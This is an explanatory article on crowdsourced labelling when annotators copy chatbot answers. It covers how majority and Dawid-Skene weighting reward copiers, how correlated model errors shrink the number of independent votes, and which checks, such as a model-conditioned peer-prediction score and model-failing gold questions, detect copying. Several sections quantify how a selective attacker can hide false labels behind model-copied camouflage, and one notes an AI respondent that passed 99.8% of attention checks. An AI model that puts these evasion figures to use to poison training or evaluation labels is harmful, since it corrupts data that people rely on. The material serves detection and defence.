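When most of the annotators on an item copy the same model, its mistakes become the consensus, and annotators who read the item themselves are rated less reliable for disagreeing. This can happen without an attacker, even if the copiers don't know about each other. Copying can still improve the labels if the model is accurate enough, but it defeats the purpose when a requester wants independent human judgment.

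### Three copiers against two careful annotators

Suppose five people label the same 100 posts as toxic or harmless. A and B read every post and are each right 90% of the time. C, D and E submit the answers of one chatbot, which is right 85% of the time. The chatbot calls one toxic post harmless, so even though A and B label it correctly, the vote is three to two for the wrong label.

Reliability weighting can let a careful minority outweigh the majority if its members have matched the consensus on other items, but it can't do so here. C, D and E copy the chatbot and form the majority on all 100 posts, so the Dawid-Skene model always starts from the chatbot's answer. The copiers match that answer on every post, while A and B match it on only 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78% of posts.

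| Annotators | Label on the disputed post | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy | Weight they deserve | Weight they get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | toxic | 0.90 | 0.78 | 2.20 | 1.27 |
| C, D and E | harmless | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.73 | 4.60 |

(The table caps the copiers' estimated accuracy at 0.99 instead of 1.)

The copiers' weights add up to 13.8 and the careful annotators' to 2.5, so the Dawid-Skene model gives odds of about 77,000 to 1 that the post is harmless. Further rounds don't change this result. If the requester knew that C, D and E had all submitted the same copied answer, they would count it once, and the correct odds would be (9 × 9) / 5.67, or about 14 to 1, that the post is toxic.

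If C, D and E had instead read the posts themselves, each been right 75% of the time, and made unrelated mistakes, the majority of the five would have been right on 95.3% of posts. With copying, the majority was right on 85%, the chatbot's own accuracy. Copying improved each copier's labels but made the consensus less accurate. It also raised the average agreement between two annotators from 69% to 85%, so a requester who monitored agreement would have thought the data had improved.

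Copiers rarely form a majority unless many annotators copy a model's answers. With five randomly assigned annotators per item, copiers are the majority on about 21% of items if a third of the workforce copies, and on 6% if a fifth does. If people copied on only 1% of submissions, as the donated ChatGPT histories suggest for Prolific, copiers would be the majority on about one item in 100,000.

### When the most accurate annotator gets a low score

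The same penalty appears in real data when the annotators are models. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, De-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026) had 11 models from six developers sort 1,000 news articles into four topics. Agreement among the models had an alpha of 0.902, which most requesters would consider excellent, but their majority vote matched the dataset's labels on only 87.4% of articles.

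Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate of the 11 models, at 91.3%, but ranked tenth in agreement with the majority, at 93.6%. Grok 4.1 Fast ranked first in agreement, at 97.4%, but was 86.2% accurate. If a requester weighted each model by the log-odds of its agreement rate, Grok would get 3.62 and Gemini 2.68. Weights based on their true accuracies would be 1.83 for Grok and 2.35 for Gemini.

The penalty nearly disappears when the majority is almost always right. On a task that asked what kind of thing an encyclopedia entry described, such as a company or a plant, the majority was 98.5% accurate. The model that agreed most with the majority was also 98.5% accurate, just behind the best model at 98.7%.

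### Do different models make the same mistakes?

C, D and E might have used three different chatbots. A majority vote would cancel most of the chatbots' mistakes if those mistakes were unrelated, but several studies have found that they are substantially correlated.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. The overlap was greater in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models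 was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

With two labels, annotators who are wrong always choose the same wrong label, so what matters is whether they are wrong on the same items. Researchers measure this as a correlation r between errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. The number of independent votes that n annotators are worth is roughly

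n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The models were 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes carried only as much information as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent votes. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The formula measures how much information is lost to correlation and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

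*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had labelled whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Together, the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts of events and found that the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, against a typical 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters.

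| Annotators | Correlation between errors | Independent votes they are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| Six leading and five small models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Three models, forecasting (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.2 |
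| Three people, forecasting (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.1–0.3 | 1.9–2.5 |

(The last two rows apply the formula to the reported correlations.)

A requester therefore can't assume that copiers who use different brands of model will make different errors. Mixing leading models with small ones helps, because their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 in Hossain and colleagues' test. But people who copy to save effort probably use the popular chatbots, which resemble each other more.

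Some of this correlation comes from items that are hard for everyone. Kohli grouped items by how much the 100 people disagreed about them and found that difficulty, measured this way, explained only a small part of the shortfall. Kohli also simulated groups of ten human annotators by drawing from the 100 labels per item, and these groups were worth four to six independent votes. However, the answer key was the majority label from the 100 people, so some of the models' "errors" are defensible minority readings.

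Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent annotators of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Using the Dawid-Skene model to combine their labels didn't solve this. It was 70.7% accurate, against 72.0% for a majority vote, and on three other datasets it did about the same as the majority or slightly better. Even a method that used the known answers to weight the models closed at most 11% of the gap between their accuracy and what independent annotators would have achieved.

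### High agreement from a common source

Agreement is highest when every answer comes from a single model. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, crowd workers, students and the model Gemma 3 27B marked which aspects of a restaurant, such as food or service, each sentence of a German review praised or criticized. Gemma ran five times with a setting that makes its answers vary, and each run counted as a separate annotator. The paper measured agreement with F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how far two sets of labels overlap.

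| | Choosing aspect and sentiment | Also marking the exact words |
|---|---|---|
| Five runs of Gemma | 97.2 | 90.2 |
| Crowd workers | 79.0 | 32.4 |
| Students | 63.4 | 50.5 |

The students' 63.4 is low partly because two of them misread the instructions.

The researchers then trained other models on each set of labels and tested them against labels that two experts had agreed on. In the simpler task, the choice of annotators changed each of the four training methods' scores by at most about 1.5 points. In the harder task, Gemma's labels gave better results than the crowd workers' and about the same as the students'. The best results with three of the four methods came from a single expert's labels, which had no agreement score.

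The researchers conclude that high agreement doesn't guarantee quality. They couldn't rule out that some of the crowd workers and students had used language models, even though the instructions forbade outside help.

### Showing annotators a model's suggestions

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how people label text when they see the same suggestions and can reject them. They recruited 410 annotators on Prolific to label excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. In the New York set, five people read each of 200 excerpts, mostly about COVID-19 and vaccination, and chose from 20 themes. A control group saw no suggestions. The others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or highlighted in advance.

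Of the labels that GPT-4 proposed, 40% were applied by at least three of the five annotators in the control group, compared with 81–87% among annotators who saw the suggestions. The share applied by all five rose from 8% to 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident but weren't faster. They failed the questions that tested basic understanding about as often as the control group, so such checks would not have revealed that anything had changed.

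The suggestions also changed the results. Annotators in the control group found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccination decision on data, while those who saw the text suggestions found 19. An analyst would have reported this motive as rare using the control group's annotations and as common using the other group's.

GPT-4's average F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was also much higher against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions (0.79) than against the control group's majority labels (0.47). Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The two models matched each other (F1 of 0.62) better than either matched the unaided annotators, which suggests that the labels of annotators who secretly consulted different models would still have shifted in a similar direction.

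Schroeder and colleagues point out that giving several annotators the same model's suggestions inherently raises agreement scores. Their annotators were paid to review the suggestions and took longer per excerpt than the control group, although they spent part of that time on an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. Annotators who copy the model without reading the items would presumably follow it more closely. But the researchers chose a deliberately ambiguous task, and people may hold to their own view more firmly when the answer is clear.

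### How copying helps a selective attacker

A selective attacker's camouflage labels previously had to match honest judgment to pass agreement checks. When other annotators also copy the model's labels, the attacker's labels match theirs too, including on items where the model is wrong.

Suppose a model labels 85% of items correctly, people who read the items label 80% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The requester compares each annotator with the majority of five others and removes anyone who agrees with it less than 70% of the time. The last column shows the largest share of false labels an attacker could submit and still pass, if the false labels never match the consensus.

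| Share of the other annotators who copy the model | Accepted labels that are right | Honest reader's agreement | Agreement of the model's answers | False labels an attacker can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 76.5% | 80.9% | 13.5% |
| One third | 91.8% | 75.1% | 89.9% | 22.2% |
| Half | 89.0% | 73.4% | 94.5% | 25.9% |
| All | 85.0% | 71.0% | 100% | 30.0% |

The cut-off becomes easier for the attacker to meet and harder for honest annotators. In the last row, an honest annotator scored on 50 items would fall below 70% more than a third of the time. A requester who raised the cut-off to catch the attacker would remove honest annotators first, leaving copiers as a larger share of the workforce.

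Whether copiers help the attacker on the target items depends on the model's label. If the model labels a target correctly, the copiers vote against the false label, and their inflated weights make that label less likely to be accepted. If the model makes the mistake the attacker wants, the copiers vote for the false label too. The requester then sees several well-rated annotators giving the same wrong label and can't tell from the labels which of them, if any, did it on purpose.

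### Choosing which annotators to keep

Requesters who distrust agreement might instead keep annotators who are consistent with themselves. In *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF ratings reflect genuine preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) show that this choice also changes the consensus.

They used a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. For each person, they compared how much the ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied within random groups of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. They then simulated panels of five annotators, counting a request as harmful if most of the panel rated it above the middle of the scale. Removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests.

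According to the appendix, 17 requests flipped when only consistent annotators remained and 11 when only inconsistent ones did, compared with panels drawn from everyone. Some flips are expected with so few votes, since a small change can reverse a nearly even panel. The consistency measure is also imperfect, because requests within one theme differ in how harmful they are, and an annotator who distinguishes carefully between them looks inconsistent.

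The result does show that removing annotators to reduce noise can also shift the consensus, which became stricter here because the people who stayed had stricter views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models, which learn to predict human ratings in RLHF.

A consistency filter might also favor copiers. In another dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, whereas five runs of Gemma gave nearly identical labels. Nobody seems to have tested whether such filters favor copiers, and models can be inconsistent too. Those in the advertising study often changed their choice when the order of the options changed. If the filter did favor copiers, the consensus would move towards the model's judgments of harm.

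### When copying improves the labels

Copying isn't always bad for the data. On tasks with a clear answer, an accurate model makes fewer mistakes than many paid annotators, so a requester who only needs correct labels may be better off when annotators copy it. The 98.5% accuracy on encyclopedia entries supports this, and Gemma's labels were more useful than the crowd's even on the harder restaurant task. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, found that the majority vote of three models matched the human consensus well on clearly defined categories but less well on nuanced ones such as satire.

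However, copying improves the consensus only if the model is more accurate than the consensus it replaces, which is harder than being more accurate than a typical annotator. In the example with five annotators, a chatbot that was right 85% of the time improved the individual labels of people who were right 75% of the time, but it would have needed to be right more than 95.3% of the time to improve the majority vote. Where requesters collect only one label per item, the model only has to be more accurate than the annotator, so copying helps more easily.

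Even an accurate model is no use for some purposes:

- **Testing models.** Labels copied from a model overstate its accuracy, as they did for GPT-4 and Llama. They also distort comparisons between models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key, less accurate models scored higher than they should have because they shared its mistakes, and more accurate ones scored lower.
- **Measuring opinion.** Copying replaces the range of opinion that the requester wants to measure with a single view. Even honest majority voting has this problem to some degree, and *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* cautions that it can override reasonable minority interpretations.
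- **Training a chatbot on human preferences.** Copied choices teach the new model what an older model would have chosen, including any preference that models share and people don't.
- **Finding a model's mistakes.** Human labels are most valuable on the items that models get wrong, and those are the items on which copying does the damage.
- **Judging how certain a label is.** Five copies of one answer look unanimous, so the requester won't think to order another label.

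Where the reply holds, the requester has little reason to pay people for copies of a model's labels. Buying the labels directly from the model is far cheaper, and the requester then knows to count them as one vote.

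## Which checks still detect annotators who copy a model?

The most promising check for clicked answers is to ask a model the same questions and give annotators credit only for agreement that the model's answers don't explain. The requester doesn't need to know the right labels. In a simulation with real preference data, this score ranked an honest worker above a cheater 85% of the time, against 68% for the Dawid-Skene model. Nobody has tested it on a selective attacker, and it becomes less useful as models become more accurate. Most other checks in use work on prose or on inattentive people, and few help when an annotator copies a model's choice.

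### Why ordinary peer prediction rewards copiers

Peer prediction scores annotators by the statistical relation between their answers and their peers' answers, without an answer key. One common version, correlated agreement, gives annotators a point when they match a peer on the same item and subtracts a point when their answer on one item matches that peer's answer on a different item. Annotators who always answer "harmless" match their peers equally often in both cases, so they score zero on average.

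The method works if annotators can agree only by doing the task. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) pointed out that people can often agree with less effort. For example, students who grade each other's essays can agree by looking at length or formatting. The paper proves that if a scoring rule uses only the annotators' reports, and its designer doesn't know in advance how their answers relate, it can't guarantee that honest effort always earns every annotator the highest reward. Such a rule can't distinguish the signal the requester wants from any other signal that annotators share.

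Annotators can all get the same chatbot's answers with little effort, and those answers are usually right. Suppose half of 200 posts are toxic, people label 80% of posts correctly, a chatbot labels 85% correctly, and all their mistakes are unrelated. A pair's score is how often their labels match on the same post minus how often they would match on randomly paired posts, which is 50% here. Two honest annotators match on 68% of posts and score 0.18. An honest annotator and one who copies the chatbot match on 71% and score 0.21. Two copiers match on every post and score 0.50.

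### Scoring what the model's answers don't explain

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapted correlated agreement to this problem. (The conference version has the title *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*.) Their requester scores an annotator as follows:

1. Ask a model to label the items.
2. Sort the items into groups by the model's answer, so that all the posts it called "toxic" are in one group.
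3. For each item the annotator labelled, pick a random peer who labelled it too, and add a point if their labels match.
4. Pick a different item from the same group that this peer labelled, and subtract a point if the annotator's label on the first item matches the peer's label on the second.
5. Average the points within each group, then average the groups, counting larger groups for more.

In the example above, the model called 100 posts toxic, and 85 of them really are. This is what happens in that group when the peer is honest:

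| Annotator | Matches the peer on the same post | Matches the peer across different posts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, right 80% of the time | 68.0% | 58.8% | 0.092 |
| Copier with the same answers as the requester's model | 71.0% | 71.0% | 0 |
| Coin-tosser | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |

Among the posts that the model called toxic, the copier always answers "toxic". The peer answers "toxic" on 71% of them, so the two agree 71% of the time whether or not their labels come from the same post. Honest annotators earn their points on the 15 harmless posts that the model got wrong, because they both tend to answer "harmless" on those. The same happens in reverse for the posts that the model called harmless. Plain agreement ranks the copier above the honest annotator, 71% to 68%, but this score reverses the order.

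Some tasks have more than two possible answers, such as a five-point scale from "A is clearly better" to "B is clearly better". For these tasks, the requester first uses the data to decide which pairs of answers match. Two answers match if, within a group, they occur together on the same item more often than expected by chance. For example, "A is clearly better" and "A is slightly better" could match.

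The copier scores zero only if their chatbot gave the same answers as the requester's. A copier who used a different model, also right 85% of the time but with unrelated mistakes, would score 0.107, more than the honest annotator's 0.092. Real models share many mistakes, so this is close to a worst case, but the choice of model matters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a requester who doesn't know which model people use should compute the score once for each likely model and keep the lowest result. In a simulation where copiers chose between two models at random, this method did better than the alternatives across the settings they tried.

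### The test on simulated cheaters

Nobody knows who cheated in real datasets, so Zhang and colleagues added the cheaters themselves. Their main dataset had 10,461 questions that asked which of two chatbot answers was better. Two ordinary workers and two experts, all recruited on Prolific, answered each one, and the average person answered about 180. The researchers replaced some of these people with three kinds of cheater:

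- Copiers submitted a model's answer every time.
- Random cheaters drew answers at random, in the same proportions as the real data.
- Biased cheaters gave the dataset's most common answer 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.

The share of each kind varied between 0 and 20%. The researchers then measured the AUC, which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen real worker above a randomly chosen cheater, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. When GPT-4 supplied both the copiers' answers and the requester's, the new score had an average AUC of 0.85, against 0.68 for the Dawid-Skene model and 0.65 for plain agreement. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, the new score's AUC was 0.77 or lower. The Dawid-Skene model's was 0.41 or lower, so it ranked cheaters above real workers more often than not.

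The advantage on this dataset depended on which model the copiers used:

| Copiers' model | Plain agreement | Dawid-Skene model | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The Dawid-Skene model did as well or better when annotators copied the four weaker models. Those models' answers probably differed enough from people's that the copiers looked like bad annotators. GPT-4's answers were more closely related to the experts' answers than the experts' answers were to each other, so its copiers looked like good annotators. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's popular chatbots are presumably more like GPT-4 in this respect than like the other four.

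The results were more uniform on a second dataset, in which five Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each of 3,459 social media comments was hateful, offensive or toxic. The new score beat the Dawid-Skene model for all five copied models on all three questions, by 0.03 to 0.14.

These figures measure how well the score separates real workers from all three kinds of cheater combined, not from copiers alone. They also rest on the assumption that every real worker was honest. Some real workers scored below the average cheater, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of these workers may have cheated and others may have been given unusually hard questions.

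An AUC of 0.85 is not enough to justify dismissing anyone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 annotators cheat, and the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. A cut-off low enough to spare most honest annotators would miss many cheaters, but one high enough to flag 80 cheaters would also flag about 240 honest annotators, so three out of four people flagged would be honest. At the Dawid-Skene model's AUC of 0.68, flagging 80 cheaters would also flag more than 500 honest annotators.

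The check costs little to run. A small model can label a thousand short comments for a few cents, and in most of the tests, the check beat ordinary correlated agreement with model answers for only half of the items.

### What Zhang and colleagues proved

The first of the paper's two guarantees covers simple cheating, in which annotators judge a random share of their items honestly and submit noise or a model's answers for the rest. Honest work then earns a higher average score than any such mixture. The guarantee assumes that, once we know the requester's model answers, the labels of two honest annotators are still more closely related than those of two copiers, or of a copier and an honest annotator.

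Zhang and colleagues tested this condition by running each of the five models three times on every dataset. When the copiers and the requester used the same model, the condition held except for GPT-4 on the preference data, where two copiers' answers were more closely related than two people's (0.256 against 0.225 on a measure that is 0 for unrelated answers). Running the same model twice produces slightly different answers, and those differences weren't purely random, so the requester's single run didn't account for everything the copiers shared.

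This exception occurred in the same setting that produced the 0.85. The score probably still worked there because copiers made up at most 20% of the crowd, so most of their peers were honest. The test didn't include larger groups of copiers, who would match each other more often. A requester might reduce the problem by running the model several times and grouping items by the whole pattern of answers, although this would leave fewer items in each group.

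The second guarantee is much stronger. Under it, no strategy can beat honest work by more than a small margin, even if an annotator reads the item, consults a model and then decides how to combine the two. It requires the requester's model answers to account for nearly all of the relation between different copiers' answers, and between a copier's answers and the truth. The data contradicted both requirements. Even separate runs of the same model remained related after controlling for the requester's run. The paper also constructs a case with some leftover relation in which combining one's own judgment with the model's answer scores better than honest work, so the requirements can't simply be dropped.

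In some tasks, the requester has to learn from the data which answers count as a match. Copiers could in principle distort that step, but Zhang and colleagues also prove that they can't gain from doing so on average. The proof assumes that the two requirements hold exactly, so it offers little reassurance in practice.

### More accurate models make the check weaker

Honest annotators earn their score on the items that the model gets wrong, so they have few chances to show that they did more than copy if the model rarely makes mistakes. The next table repeats the toxic-post example for models of different accuracy. People are still right 80% of the time and match each other on 68% of posts. The last column shows roughly how many items each person must label before an honest annotator has a 90% chance of outscoring a copier, if the requester makes one random comparison per item.

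| Model's accuracy | Copier's match with an honest peer | Honest annotator's score | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 0.151 | 70 |
| 85% | 71% | 0.092 | 160 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.034 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 79% | 0.007 | 21,000 |

The check therefore works best on tasks where people can still answer questions that models get wrong, which are also the tasks where human labels are most worth buying. On a task where the model is right 99% of the time, copying it does little harm to label accuracy.

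Zhang and colleagues also warn that if models become much better than people at a task, any remaining agreement among honest annotators may come from shared mistakes. For example, if most people misread a sarcastic post as sincere and the model doesn't, the annotators who misread it would score higher.

### What the score would do to a selective attacker

A selective attacker who takes camouflage labels from a model earns nothing for them, since they add nothing to the answers the requester already has. The false labels on target items earn nothing either, and usually cost points because honest peers disagree with them. The attacker should therefore end up near the bottom, next to the copiers. These are the scores in the toxic-post example if the attacker falsifies the labels of ten posts in each group of 100 and chooses posts that the model labelled correctly:

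| Annotator | Score |
|---|---|
| Honest annotator | 0.092 |
| Attacker who reads the posts and falsifies 10% | 0.077 |
| Copier | 0 |
| Attacker who copies the model and falsifies 10% | −0.018 |

This is our own calculation, and nobody has published a test of it. The first guarantee assumes that annotators cheat on items at random, so it doesn't cover a selective attacker, who chooses which labels to falsify. Zhang and colleagues exclude such strategies because they consider them closer to malice than to laziness. They conclude that detecting arbitrary cheating may require a requester to check a substantial number of labels against the truth.

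The table suggests that the score has two limits. First, it would detect the attacker's camouflage, not the false labels. With 180 items, chance alone moves a score by about 0.05 in either direction, so the gap between −0.018 and 0 is far too small to show which of two low scorers was an attacker. Second, an attacker who reads the items still scores almost as well as an honest annotator. This attack predates language models, and Tahmasebian and colleagues' simulation showed that the Dawid-Skene model handles it badly. If the score works as the calculation suggests, it stops attackers from using a language model to build a reputation without doing the work.

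### Peer prediction with colluding adversaries

In an earlier paper, *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021) considered a crowd in which most annotators want to maximize their pay and a fixed share are adversaries who want to sabotage the data. The adversaries may collude and report anything. The requester pays each annotator according to how closely their answers relate to a peer's. They examined whether adversaries can distort these payments so much that honest work no longer earns the most.

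Under a simple payment rule, annotators who copy a model might earn more than honest ones. The paper's bound allows a dishonest strategy to earn more than honesty by up to about four times the adversaries' share of the crowd. If 10% of annotators are adversaries, the extra payment could reach 0.4, while two honest annotators who are right 80% of the time earn only 0.18 from the rule on a balanced task. The bound is therefore too loose to be a useful guarantee.

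The paper's better rule removes the slack as the numbers of annotators and tasks grow. It pairs each annotator with every other one on a separate batch of items. An adversary can then spoil only their own batches, which are easier to discount than false answers scattered through all the data. The method for discounting them is proven to work only if adversaries make up less than one in 900 annotators, and the version for the Dawid-Skene model requires a share at least three times smaller. A better method of discounting bad batches would raise these limits.

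Even then, the result protects the honest annotators' incentives but not the labels. The adversaries don't respond to pay, and Schoenebeck and colleagues leave detecting and punishing them to future work. The self-interested annotators they study also have no chatbot to consult. Combining the two papers to study a crowd with both copiers and saboteurs seems an obvious next step, but nobody appears to have taken it.

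### Other checks

The table compares several other checks requesters can use against a copier and against a selective attacker whose camouflage labels come from a model.

| Check | Copier | Selective attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | Passes | Passes |
| Ordinary gold questions | Passes if the model is accurate | Passes unless a gold question is also a target |
| Gold questions that models get wrong | Fails, until models improve | Fails because of the camouflage |
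| Expert relabeling of random items | Passes if the model is accurate | Usually passes if targets are rare |
| Expert relabeling of every item on one topic | Passes if the model is accurate | Fails if the requester picks the right topic |
| Behavior logs | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
| Identity checks | Passes | Passes, but can't easily run many accounts |

The checks researchers use most often are among the weakest for detecting annotators who copy a model. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 31 researchers had taken precautions against model use but still saw answers they believed a model had written. Of these, 21 had warned workers not to use models, 19 had included attention checks, ten had blocked copying and pasting, and six had added CAPTCHAs. This group excludes researchers whose precautions worked. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey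 Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks.

**Gold questions that models get wrong.** A requester can look for items on which a large panel of people agree and several leading models give the same wrong answer. Such items should exist for many tasks. In Kohli's tests, all nine models sometimes contradicted the majority of a 100-person panel, although the panel was sometimes divided.

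A few such questions can catch most copiers. Suppose honest annotators answer 90% of them correctly, a copier's model answers 20% correctly, and the requester requires at least six correct answers out of ten. An honest annotator then fails about once in 600 attempts, and the copier passes about once in 150. Models tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens agreement checks but means these questions also work on people who use a model the requester didn't test.

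The questions stop working when models learn to answer them. If a new model answers half of them correctly, a copier passes 38% of the time. Gressel, Pankajakshan and Mirsky (2024) tested nine leading models on tasks meant to expose chatbots posing as humans in conversation. The tasks, which are easy for people and hard for models, succeeded in 78.4% of cases. Models have improved a great deal since then, so requesters would need to retest their questions whenever a major model comes out. They would also need to keep adding new questions, because Checco and colleagues showed that annotators who share information can recognize repeated gold questions.

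A selective attacker fails these questions for the same reason a copier does. But a failure doesn't show which of the two an annotator is, and an attacker who reads the items passes.

**Expert relabeling.** Comparing annotators with a trusted expert avoids relying on a consensus that may be corrupted. Gao and colleagues analyzed a simple scheme in which an expert evaluates a random share of items, and the requester pays annotators for matching the expert on those and a flat amount for the rest. They proved that adding peer prediction increases the number of expert labels needed to keep annotators honest, for all the peer-prediction rules they knew of that could be combined with expert labels. Under the simple scheme, nobody gains by coordinating with other annotators, so honest work pays best whatever the others do.

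That result assumes that people's only alternative to working is a low-effort signal of no value. A model may be right more often than the annotator who copies it, and then the scheme rewards copying. The scheme still gives the requester a reliable estimate of label accuracy, which agreement between annotators no longer does when many of them copy.

Random relabeling is a poor way to find rare false labels. If an attacker falsifies ten of 1,000 labels and an expert relabels a random 50, the chance that the sample includes any of the ten is about 40%. An honest annotator who is right 80% of the time would disagree with the expert on about ten of the 50, so one more disagreement would not expose the attacker.

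The expert's time is better spent on the topics where false labels would do the most damage. If the attacker's ten false labels all concern one topic and the expert relabels everything on it, the attacker will be wrong on all ten items. An honest annotator would do that badly about once in ten million times. The evidence is much weaker if five attackers falsify two labels each, because an honest annotator gets two out of two items wrong 4% of the time. The requester could then check whether mistakes on the topic mostly favor one side. These checks require guessing what an attacker would want, and they only work on tasks where the expert's answer is more than just another opinion.

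Xu and Malkin found behavior logs of typing and pasting useful for free text, but such logs contain little information about a click. The main sign left is switching between browser tabs, which was a poor guide to suspected model use even in their survey, with many false alarms and many misses. The logs record only what happens on the page, so they can't distinguish a person who looked up a word from one who asked a model for the answer, and they don't show motive.

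Software that completes the whole task may be easier to detect than a person who copies a model. Retraction Watch reports that Prolific's authenticity check flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and none of the 124 completed by people. With samples of this size, the true error rates could still be as high as 2–3%. The check also addresses a different problem from copying, where a real person enters the answers.

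Identity checks that tie each account to a real person limit how many accounts one attacker can run, but a verified person can copy a model as easily as an anonymous one. Accounts can also change hands after the check. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell Mechanical Turk worker IDs, so a requester who relies on identity would have to confirm it again during the work. Even a reliable check helps little when a project has six annotators or collects one label per item, because an attacker then needs only one account.
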